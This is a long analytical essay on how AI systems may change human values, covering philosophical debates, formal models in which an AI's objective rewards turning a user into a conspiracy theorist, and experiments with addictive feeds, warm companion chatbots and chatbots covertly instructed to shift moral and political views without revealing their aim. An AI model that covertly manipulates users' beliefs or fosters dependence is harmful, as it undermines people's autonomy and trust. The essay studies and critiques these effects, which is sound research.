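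The main difficulty is that there is no agreed way to find moral truths or to show that they exist. Evolutionary debunking arguments make this worse. According to them, natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, which gives little reason to expect those beliefs to be true. The same doubt applies to the beliefs people would use to judge whether a later generation's values had improved.

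In describing the problem, Christiano said that society's values will evolve and that "we have preferences about how they evolve". Wei Dai objected that this assumes there are no moral facts. He said mathematicians would not describe themselves as having preferences about how their beliefs evolve. They want true beliefs, and their preferences about the process are only their best guesses at how to get them. An AI designer who assumes there are no moral facts may settle for helping users change in the ways they want to, rather than take on the harder task of helping them find out what is right.

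Wei Dai also thought that Christiano's wording made failure sound less serious. If there are true values and people fail to find them, the whole universe could be used for the wrong ends. But if people have only preferences about how their values change, then even after an unwelcome change the universe would still be used for values they hold, "so not all is lost".

Christiano didn't think his wording implied this, or that the version without moral facts was any easier. A person's preferences about their own development can be complicated, can depend on facts they don't know, and can be hard to state correctly. Someone who believes in moral truth can also prefer that their values end up matching the truth. He suspected that moral facts would, if anything, make the problem easier, because they would give people something to check their changing views against. He asked Wei Dai for an example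 of an error that is possible if there are moral facts but has no close counterpart if there are none.

Wei Dai answered with the example of a user who asks an AI to help them find their true values by some method. If there are no moral facts, he said, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to use that method. If there are moral facts, the AI can also use its own understanding of ethics to predict whether the method will work, and warn the user if it won't. Christiano replied that he had never meant "want" so narrowly. He meant what a person wants in an idealised sense, which already allows the AI to warn them about a consideration that would change their mind.

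This reply answers much of the objection as it applies to designing an AI, since either view gives the AI a reason to warn a user who is about to make a mistake. It does less to answer Wei Dai's point about the size of the loss. Suppose a society's idealised preferences are cruel. Fulfilling them is a success by the society's own standard if there are no moral facts, but if there are, it may be a disaster that no amount of reflection by that society would reveal. Wei Dai conceded that moral facts might make the problem easier in some ways, but maintained that people can be wrong about their values in more ways if such facts exist, and that the problem is harder still if it includes working out which view of ethics is correct.

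They also differed over the word "corruption". Wei Dai preferred to ask how AI could be used to prevent corruption. Christiano avoided the word because he thought it suggested too sharp a line, and because listeners tended to assume the speaker wanted values never to change.

### Giving way to later generations

Christiano worries less about drift between generations than about many other ways of losing influence. One reason is that the present generation benefited from being able to depart from earlier generations' values. If medieval Europeans had fixed their values permanently, nobody alive today would have had the chance to reject them. People who are glad that this didn't happen have some reason to give their descendants the same freedom. His other reason is that later generations may be more right.

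Calling this a debt slightly overstates the ancestors' generosity, since most of them gave way because they died. But the argument depends on which policy people would want every generation to follow if they did not know which generation they would belong to, not on the ancestors' kindness. A policy of locking values in would favour whichever generation first had the power to do it. Pettigrew also appeals to past sacrifice in his argument about past selves, but he concludes that the beneficiary should give weight to the benefactor's values, whereas Christiano concludes that the beneficiary should make room for someone new.

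Christiano makes an exception for changes unlike any that came before. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he suggested that human values may have become "hardened" against natural kinds of change and may hold up less well against new kinds. Also, no one alive today inherited values from ancestors whom machines had persuaded. The exception is reasonable but hard to apply, because writing and factory work were once new too, and someone who disliked their effects could have used the same exception to resist them.

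The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Christiano. He argues that human culture already allows a very wide range of values, and that genetic engineering will widen that range. Human minds copied into software would be just as flexible, and perhaps more so if their owners could edit them. AI systems could in principle have any values, but Hanson expects them at first to fill roles that humans fill now or used to fill. He therefore sees no reason for people who worry about value drift to focus on AI.

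Hanson concedes that AI may speed up change, but thinks this matters mostly to people who care moderately about the future. Someone who cares only about the next few years will see little drift either way. Someone who cares equally about every century to come cares mostly about times so distant that values will have drifted at either speed.

In the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson describes future human-level AIs as "literally our descendants" and says that an instinct to fight them for being strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. In his earlier essay there, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes much of the hostility to AI to prejudice against metal minds and fear of change. In the blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that people who fear AI more than future humans must believe that human descendants are far less likely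 to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster, and he asks how sure they are of that.

His critics answer this last question by pointing to human biology, which pushes people strongly towards some values, such as affection for their children. An AI need not share those tendencies. Human biology has also stayed much the same through every past change in culture, so a long history of tolerable drift among humans is weak evidence of what would happen without that biology.

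A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* accepts that drift is not specific to AI but thinks AI makes it urgent, because everything will change much faster. The commenter adds that earlier humans would not endorse losing their values to later humans either. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that ordinary human descendants would eventually drift until their world was worthless by present standards. He concludes that anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to control human drift more, too.

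Hanson seems right that drift is an old problem and that people often overlook it when humans are the ones changing. But a change can be normal without being good. His appeal to evolution adds little, because natural selection does not determine what people should care about.

Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes a 2017 remark that in larger and more complex systems, "it becomes harder to isolate small parts that encode 'values'". If a society's goals emerge from the interaction of laws, markets, habits and technology, there may be no separate set of values to preserve or to compare with an older set.

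### A model of changeable preferences

Much of this dispute reappears when researchers try to write down a goal for an AI whose user can change. The usual mathematical model of an AI's task is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

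$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, covering preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so the AI's actions can change either. $R_\theta$ is the person's reward function in cognitive state $\theta$. The same person may therefore score the same event differently in different cognitive states, and nothing in the model determines which score is right.

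In their simplest example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores each showing at −100, and conspiracist Bob scores it at +100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both score doing nothing at 0. Suppose also that Bob starts in his natural state and the AI plans three steps ahead.

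One obvious goal is to add up Bob's scores as he gives them at the time:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(e_0) + R_{\theta_1}(e_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(e_{H-1}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $e_t$ is what happens at step $t$, and $\theta_t$ is Bob's cognitive state at that step. Doing nothing earns 0. Showing him conspiracies every time earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so the AI converts him. If final Bob scores all three steps, conversion earns 300. If initial Bob does, it earns −300 and the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that follows his initial values will keep him one. Should he recover by chance, it will convert him again, over the objections of the man in front of it.

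Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals of this kind. With the same numbers, they give these results:

| Goal | Whose scores count | Bob starts natural | Bob starts as a conspiracist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob at each step | Converts him | Keeps him one |
| Final | Bob at the end | Converts him | Keeps him one |
| Initial | Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Shows him conspiracies once, then stops |
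| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the AI may not alter the course of his values | Leaves him alone | Lets him recover |
| Myopic | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Keeps him one |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Lets him recover |

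The philosophical standards correspond roughly to rows of the table. The earlier self's approval corresponds to the initial goal, and the later self's approval to the final goal. Idealised reflection and moral truth are both privileged goals, which work well if the designer has picked the right standard. Judging a change by the process that produced it is closest to the two goals that refer to how Bob would have changed without the AI, though under those goals any change the AI causes is suspect, even a good one.

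The last row looks safest for Bob, but that is because the AI does nothing. Suppose the material is a mathematics course, which Bob hates at first and later loves. The scores are the same, so the AI makes the same choice and never teaches him. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. We therefore can't distinguish corruption from education by the structure of the model alone.

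An AI that ignores a person's later values can still change what that person values. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit's poet, Derek wants above all to write poetry but will not start without encouragement. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An AI that follows his initial values pushes him to become a poet and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10. The natural-shifts goal has the same flaw, because without the AI Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

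Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states in which the AI can move the person from one to the other and nobody can move them back. They prove that if the person's average score per step is higher after the change than under the best policy that avoids it, an AI with the real-time goal will make the change once its horizon is long enough. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points at the start and then gains one point a day produces a net gain in less than three years. A very short horizon prevents changes with such delayed gains, but it can favour clickbait, which pleases people immediately and damages their trust later.

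The examples are small, and the model leaves out some things that matter. People in the model cannot directly express a preference about how the AI may change them. The model also excludes versions of a person that no actual course of events would produce, which rules out most idealised selves. Finally, it assumes that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing the goal is hard even with perfect knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose values are changing.

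### What freezing values would cost

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue against keeping people's values fixed, using a model of a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Fixing values is an obvious precaution if every goal that permits influence can reward the wrong kind of influence. But they cite Paul's point that tying people to their current values can close off the experiences through which values often change. They also worry about what happens if values stay fixed while circumstances change.

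The model treats values as points in a space. $V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ for the values that best fit current conditions. At each step, $M$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $V$. $V$ moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$ as the user learns from experience, and the assistant's influence pulls $V$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards $M$. Since the estimate is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls the user towards values they held in the past.

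The full model adds random exploration and the influence of neighbours. Without those, and with $E$ moving at a steady speed $v$, the rules imply that the user ends up trailing behind it at a distance of

$$\ell = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With no influence from the assistant, the distance is $v/w$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the distance is five times as large. Users may not notice, because in this model they rely on an assistant according to how well it matches their own values. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which the values of user and assistant stay close to each other while both become less suited to the world. They conclude that holding the strength of alignment constant can lock in values that no longer suit the conditions people live in, and they favour assistants that adapt.

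How much this counts against freezing depends on what $E$ represents. In the model, $E$ is whatever set of values brings the most utility under current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and they note that resisting what society is doing can be a moral necessity. In a society that rewards cruelty, $E$ would be cruel, and a user who lagged behind would be morally better than the neighbours who kept up. An assistant with a higher $\lambda$ also adapts more quickly to changes in its user's values, whatever causes them. This helps the user learn when the cause is experience, but when the cause is an addictive product, the assistant soon treats the addiction as part of what the user values.

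## Addictive media, AI-made culture and short-term wants

An assistant that treats an addiction as one of its user's values may also have helped cause the addiction. Wei Dai warned that AI systems honestly trying to help people by giving them what they like could invent things that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as much stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. Dai accepts that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he worries that AI will speed up their invention more than it speeds up learning how to handle them.

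Machine learning researchers can fool a program that labels images by searching for tiny changes to a picture that make the program mistake a panda for a gibbon. They call such inputs adversarial examples. Dai suspects that human judgments of value have them too, and that an AI could find them by accident. To learn what Paul likes best, an AI might generate thousands of games, record his reactions, and refine the ones he reacts to most. Someone looking for games that Paul would mistakenly like would search in exactly the same way.

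Suppose Paul's reaction to a game is the sum of its real worth to him and an error, and that the two are independent and each follows a bell curve. If they vary equally widely, an unusually strong reaction reflects, on average, half worth and half error. If the error varies three times as widely, it makes up nine tenths of such a reaction on average. Even then, the games he reacts to most strongly tend to be better for him than the average game. Dai's worry is justified only under a worse assumption, for example that extreme errors are much more common than extreme worth. A long enough search would then turn up games whose appeal is almost entirely error.

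Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can also reason explicitly and should be able to notice when a gut reaction is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to what they already wanted, or one can override the other. He gave cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human manipulators had already defeated this check, though they had searched far less than an AI could for ways to do so.

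### Weak self-control, spending and drift

An irresistible game can reduce its player's long-run influence in three ways, which people often confuse. Suppose a woman owns a small share of the world's resources and an AI manages it for her.

She may play until three in the morning while wishing she were asleep, and neglect her affairs the next day. This is weak self-control, since her values have not changed and she would welcome help acting on them.

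She may instead decide calmly to sell part of her share to pay for a better game. She cares about the distant future as much as she ever did, but she also wants to enjoy her evenings, so she spends some of her influence on the present.

She may instead stop caring about the distant future and come to see the game as the point of her life, and only this case is value drift.

In the multiplication model, weak self-control and spending reduce $s$, her share of influence, while drift that she would have rejected on reflection reduces $r$, the fraction of that share's worth that survives. Weak self-control can lead to drift, since years of late nights may change what she cares about, and once she no longer cares about the future, she has little reason not to spend her share.

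Offering her a lock that limits her playing time would help tell these cases apart. If her problem is weak self-control, she may well pay for the lock. If she is happily spending or her values have changed, she has no use for it. Telling the last two cases apart is harder, because it requires knowing what she valued before she started playing.

### What spending on the present costs

Spending can be expensive even if nobody's values change. Christiano returns to the 99-to-1 case and supposes that the unaligned AI devotes its whole 1% to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, which is 9.9% of the total. The AI's share of long-run influence is then

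$$\frac{1}{1 + 9.9} = \frac{1}{10.9} \approx 9.2\%,$$

about nine times what it started with.

The loss grows quickly as people save less. If humans saved half of their resources for the future, the AI would get 2% of the influence. If they saved 1%, it would get slightly more than half. So a new form of entertainment that halved people's saving would reduce their share of influence by about two percentage points if they had been saving half of their resources, but by about 17 points if they had been saving 2%.

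Christiano does not think this breaks the strategy-stealing argument. He suggests considering only people's preferences about the long run, and counting the resources behind them as the human side's stake. The AI gains a one-time advantage because this stake is smaller than 99%, but after that the two sides compete on equal terms. He adds that a majority could take the advantage back, for instance by taxing savers. In his example, a 90% tax on the AI's savings would return its share to 1%, assuming people spent the proceeds. The tax would have to spare people's own long-run savings, since taxing everyone's savings at the same rate and spending the money would leave the shares unchanged.

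The loss happens only once if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and leave it to grow, but it continues if they spend most of their returns every year. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of the total wealth and people have the other 99%, and both earn 5% a year. If the AI reinvests all its returns while people reinvest a tenth of theirs and live on the rest, the AI's wealth would catch up with theirs after about 105 years.

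Dai called Christiano's answer "too glib" because people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long run much more weight, in which case even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential value. People who gave up eight percentage points of all long-run influence for some decades of comfort might later think it a terrible trade. Christiano replied that he was also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it.

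The two were partly judging the same spending by different standards. If people would endorse the spending on reflection, they bought something they wanted, so there is no reason to call the result a failure. Otherwise the spending is a mistake, even though their values never changed.

Dai also pointed out that the advantage may recur if human values are inconsistent over time. Someone who resolves each January to start saving next year, and each year puts it off again, suffers the same loss repeatedly. Researchers have measured a very similar lack of self-control in people's phone use.

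### A lock for the phone

The standard experiment is by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group almost exactly the lock described above. This group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and users usually could not override them on the spot.

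Although setting limits was optional and unpaid, 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

In a separate treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who weren't offered the payments in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps today therefore makes people want them more tomorrow, which economists call habit formation. Participants predicted this effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. Those who knew the payments were coming could have made the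 later cuts easier by starting early, but they cut down in advance only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two treatments in that model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, estimates that the daily figure is below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

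The experiment measured behaviour, demand for limits and self-reported well-being. It is good evidence of weak self-control, since people who pay for limits on their phone use still want what those limits protect. Habit formation is a change in what people want, but the effect of the payments shrank by about four fifths within six weeks after they ended, which does not look like a change in anything as deep as a value. The experiment does not rule out drift, however. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and the data do not show which of them had always been content and which had changed their standards.

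It is also unclear how well the estimates apply to 2026. The study ran early in the pandemic with volunteers averaging 34 years old, and the surveys guided them through choosing limits. Allcott and colleagues note that short-video feeds, which may be among the most engaging designs yet, have spread widely since then. When they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

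### What feeds do to opinions

A feed can also change what people think, which is closer to value drift. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2023 that paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The assignment was random, and 4,965 people finished.

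Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off, which probably explains the difference.

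This is a small-scale example of a change that outlasts its cause. Proposals to let people recover from bad influences before they make large decisions may therefore need to do more than remove the influence. But the experiment compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default. It did not follow the same people as the algorithm was switched on and then off.

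The study measured both attitudes and behaviour. Neither switch affected the deepest attitudes it measured, which were the party people identified with and how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may be easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the feed has little effect on identities however long people use it.

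A longer experiment did find an effect on feelings towards the parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 American election. It tested five new rankings against a control group. One, for example, promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

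Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. This is tiny for an individual, but the gap has widened by only 0.6 degrees a year on average over the past few decades. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. They suspect the effect on hostility would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because their extension could not change what people saw in mobile apps.

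People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit under the new rankings and slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily drive users away. Northwestern University (2026) reports a similar result from a two-month test, in which a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific users reduced exposure to toxic content without making the feed less enjoyable. These experiments also measured attitudes, perceptions and behaviour. The results are encouraging about what a well-intentioned designer could do, but they also mean that whoever controls the ranking can shift opinions slightly in a chosen direction.

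### Companions that people like less and want more

Companion apps, in which an AI acts as a friend or partner, come closest to the product Dai described. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of such AIs on 3,534 British adults. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The others had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

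At first, people rated the versions of the AI that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when their conversations ended, and the sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants in the main trial came to want the AI more while liking it less.

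Much of this happened with warmer and colder versions alike, but the warmer ones produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. When the conversations were also about emotional and personal matters, as they usually are in companion apps, the figure was one for every 11. A month of talking to a warmer version raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, without measurably improving their emotional or social health.

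Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and created the strongest attachment, while the warmest put people off. A designer therefore can't make a companion steadily more addictive just by adding warmth. But a company that tests its product on users would still find the most effective level of warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it.

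The trials measured liking, attachment, behaviour and beliefs. Wanting something more while liking it less seems closer to weak self-control than to value drift, although nobody asked participants whether they approved of their new wants. Participants who spent the month with warmer versions also became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. Whether or not that belief is true, someone who believes that an AI can suffer may decide, without any change in values, that it deserves a share of the world's resources.

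None of these experiments tested whether people's basic values had changed, though tools for doing so exist. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a standard questionnaire about personal values to rearrange people's Twitter feeds around the values they rank highest. In one of its experiments, 141 people compared pairs of feeds and judged which one reflected a given value. Giving people the questionnaire before and after six months on different feeds would test drift more directly, although a change in their answers would not show whether the drift was corruption or growth.

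### When AI makes the culture

Dai's mechanism works on one person at a time. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a danger to whole cultures. It is part of their argument about gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes the cultural part as the claim that a flood of AI-made content changes how culture evolves and may exploit human weaknesses.

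Customs spread whether or not they are good for anyone, but a group whose customs ruin its members tends to disappear, along with its customs. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, dwindled to a handful of people. Societies have also needed their members to work, so successful cultures had to keep people alive and reasonably capable. If machines do the work, a society could stay rich even if it adopted customs that left its members helpless.

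AI could also take over much of the making and choosing of culture. Today a song or an idea has to appeal to people, at least shallowly, to spread far. If AI systems write material, select it and pass it to one another, it could spread because it suits those systems. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned in an interview with Rob Wiblin that culture is becoming an independent replicator, something that spreads because it is good at getting copied, and that it may drift in directions hostile to humans. On this view, even an AI perfectly aligned with its user is not enough protection, because competition still shapes everything around them both.

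The posts that spread on social media already differ from the ones people say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them. The study covered only the selection of posts that humans wrote, so it supports only part of the cultural argument, but it shows that a system can learn from people's clicks and still give them things they would rather not see.

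*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the old limit on culture will weaken but doubts that culture will come to harm people, for reasons it does not present as proof. AI may supply most of the culture, but humans will by default still own the capital and therefore dominate demand. People also learn from each other's mistakes. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who do well by choosing culture that helps them flourish.

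The objection seems strong when a culture would make people poor, ill or dead. Humans have powerful instincts against dying, and rich humans could pay for AI systems that warn them. The objection is weaker when the changes leave people comfortable. In the phone experiment, the payments that cut use by 39% raised well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. The companions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. If the harm is that slight, neighbours have little to notice. Spending power also offers little protection, because people with weak self-control create demand too. People copy those they admire, and if a society's values drift, its idea of who is doing well will also drift.

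The same essay then makes the best case it can for the opposite view, with a scenario that resembles Christiano's spending example. In it, people stop caring about what happens in twenty years. They prefer AI systems that play down long-run risks, and they take other people's warnings as attacks on their status. Some sensible people keep investing and hold on to their share for a while, but they are a shrinking minority. The tax on the AI's savings would probably never pass in that world, because the majority needed to impose it would no longer mind losing influence over the future.

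Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios in general include only the feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the ways societies notice a change, argue about it and organize against it. He is right that resistance is normal, and social media has met plenty of it. In March 2026, for example, a court held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But people who sue over an addiction still wish they were free of it, and a population that had come to value what its feeds and companions offered would have no such reason to sue.

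## What conversations with AI do to people's values

A chatbot can affect people's values more directly than a feed can, because people ask it what is right and it answers. Suppose a woman has stopped speaking to her brother and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. If she ends the conversation thinking she was right, her opinion of what she did has changed, but her values may not have.

She may have changed only her verdict, or her judgment of one case, perhaps because the chatbot reminded her of something her brother did. She may instead have changed her priorities, or how much weight she gives the things she cares about in a particular decision. Family loyalty and her own peace of mind both matter to her, and tonight peace of mind matters more than it did this morning. Or she may have changed a value, so that family loyalty means less to her in every situation and will still mean less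 in ten years.

Any of these changes could lead her to the same answer about her brother, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed value. A lasting change of values is the main worry for the long-run future, but a passing change of priorities could do as much damage if she made an irreversible decision while it lasted.

### Steering a moral verdict

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, deliberately used a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and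 tried to change the rating. For the other four, it made small talk, for example about whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. Its instructions were to use questions and comparisons and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

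| What the chatbot did | People | Rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The 26 people in the first row are also in the second, because they rated some scenarios low and others high. The chatbot therefore made them stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others. Ratings did not change significantly after small talk.

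Choosing the direction from the first rating creates a statistical problem called regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from day to day. Someone who gives a scenario an 8 is more likely than not to be rating it more harshly than they usually would, so their next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody argues with them. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway.

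Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the small-talk scenarios in the same way, into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Ratings in both groups showed no significant change in the five minutes between the first and second ratings, while ratings in the steered scenarios did, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

The check gives less support to the two-week effect. After two weeks, ratings in the small-talk scenarios that began above 5 had also fallen significantly, while ratings in the steered scenarios stayed about where the conversation had left them. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between steered and unsteered ratings had narrowed, and it is unclear how much remained. They do not report the comparison that would settle this, between the total two-week change in steered scenarios and that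 in small-talk scenarios that began on the same side of 5.

They do report that an overall persuasion index was still higher for the steered scenarios after two weeks, at 0.158 against 0.030. The index is the change in a rating divided by the first rating, but it works differently in the two conditions. For steered scenarios, any move in the chatbot's direction counts as positive. For small-talk scenarios, every rise counts as positive and every fall as negative. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody and regression moves an 8 to a 7 and a 3 to a 4. The steered index is then

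$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.23,$$

while the small-talk index is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.10.$$

Regression could therefore explain some of the reported difference. The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks has even less support, because the second and third ratings did not differ significantly.

Even the immediate effect may not be manipulation. Except in the rare cases where someone's rating was exactly 5, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale by raising considerations on the other side. People often become less extreme when they hear the other side, and many would be glad to have heard it. Pushing some people from 7 towards 9 would have better tested whether the chatbot could move people in either direction. It would also have helped to have a comparison group discuss the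 scenarios with a chatbot that had no target, since the actual comparison group made small talk about pets, which gave them no reason to reconsider their ratings.

The experiment also did not compare the chatbot with a human. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may outlast human influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But conforming to a group's opinion is different from discussing one's reasons for five minutes. Some political research has begun to include human persuaders. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot and others watched a human advocate argue for the same policy, though only in a video of a minute or less.

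These findings all concern people's verdicts on particular cases, which can change without a change in values. Teng and colleagues chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated moderately immoral, with only moderate confidence. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot mentioned things like the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. A participant persuaded that the manager was under pressure can still care about fairness as much as ever. The chatbot's arguments for leniency also had no significant effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which is some evidence against a deeper change.

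### How long persuasion lasts

Larger experiments on political opinions are better evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

If effects last that long, they might build up. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by an amount $s$, and a fraction $f$ of any shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

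$$\frac{s}{1-f}.$$

If 40% of a shift in opinion survives a month, a person who has one such conversation a month eventually ends up about 1.7 times as far from their original opinion as one conversation would take them. If they have one a week and the shift fades at the same rate, about 80% survives until the next conversation, and the total shift levels off at almost five times the effect of one conversation. Both estimates assume that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which may well be false.

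*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found no such build-up. The researchers gave 3,160 registered American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

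The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it fits so many everyday subjects. But lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no growing effect. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than an unmodified one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

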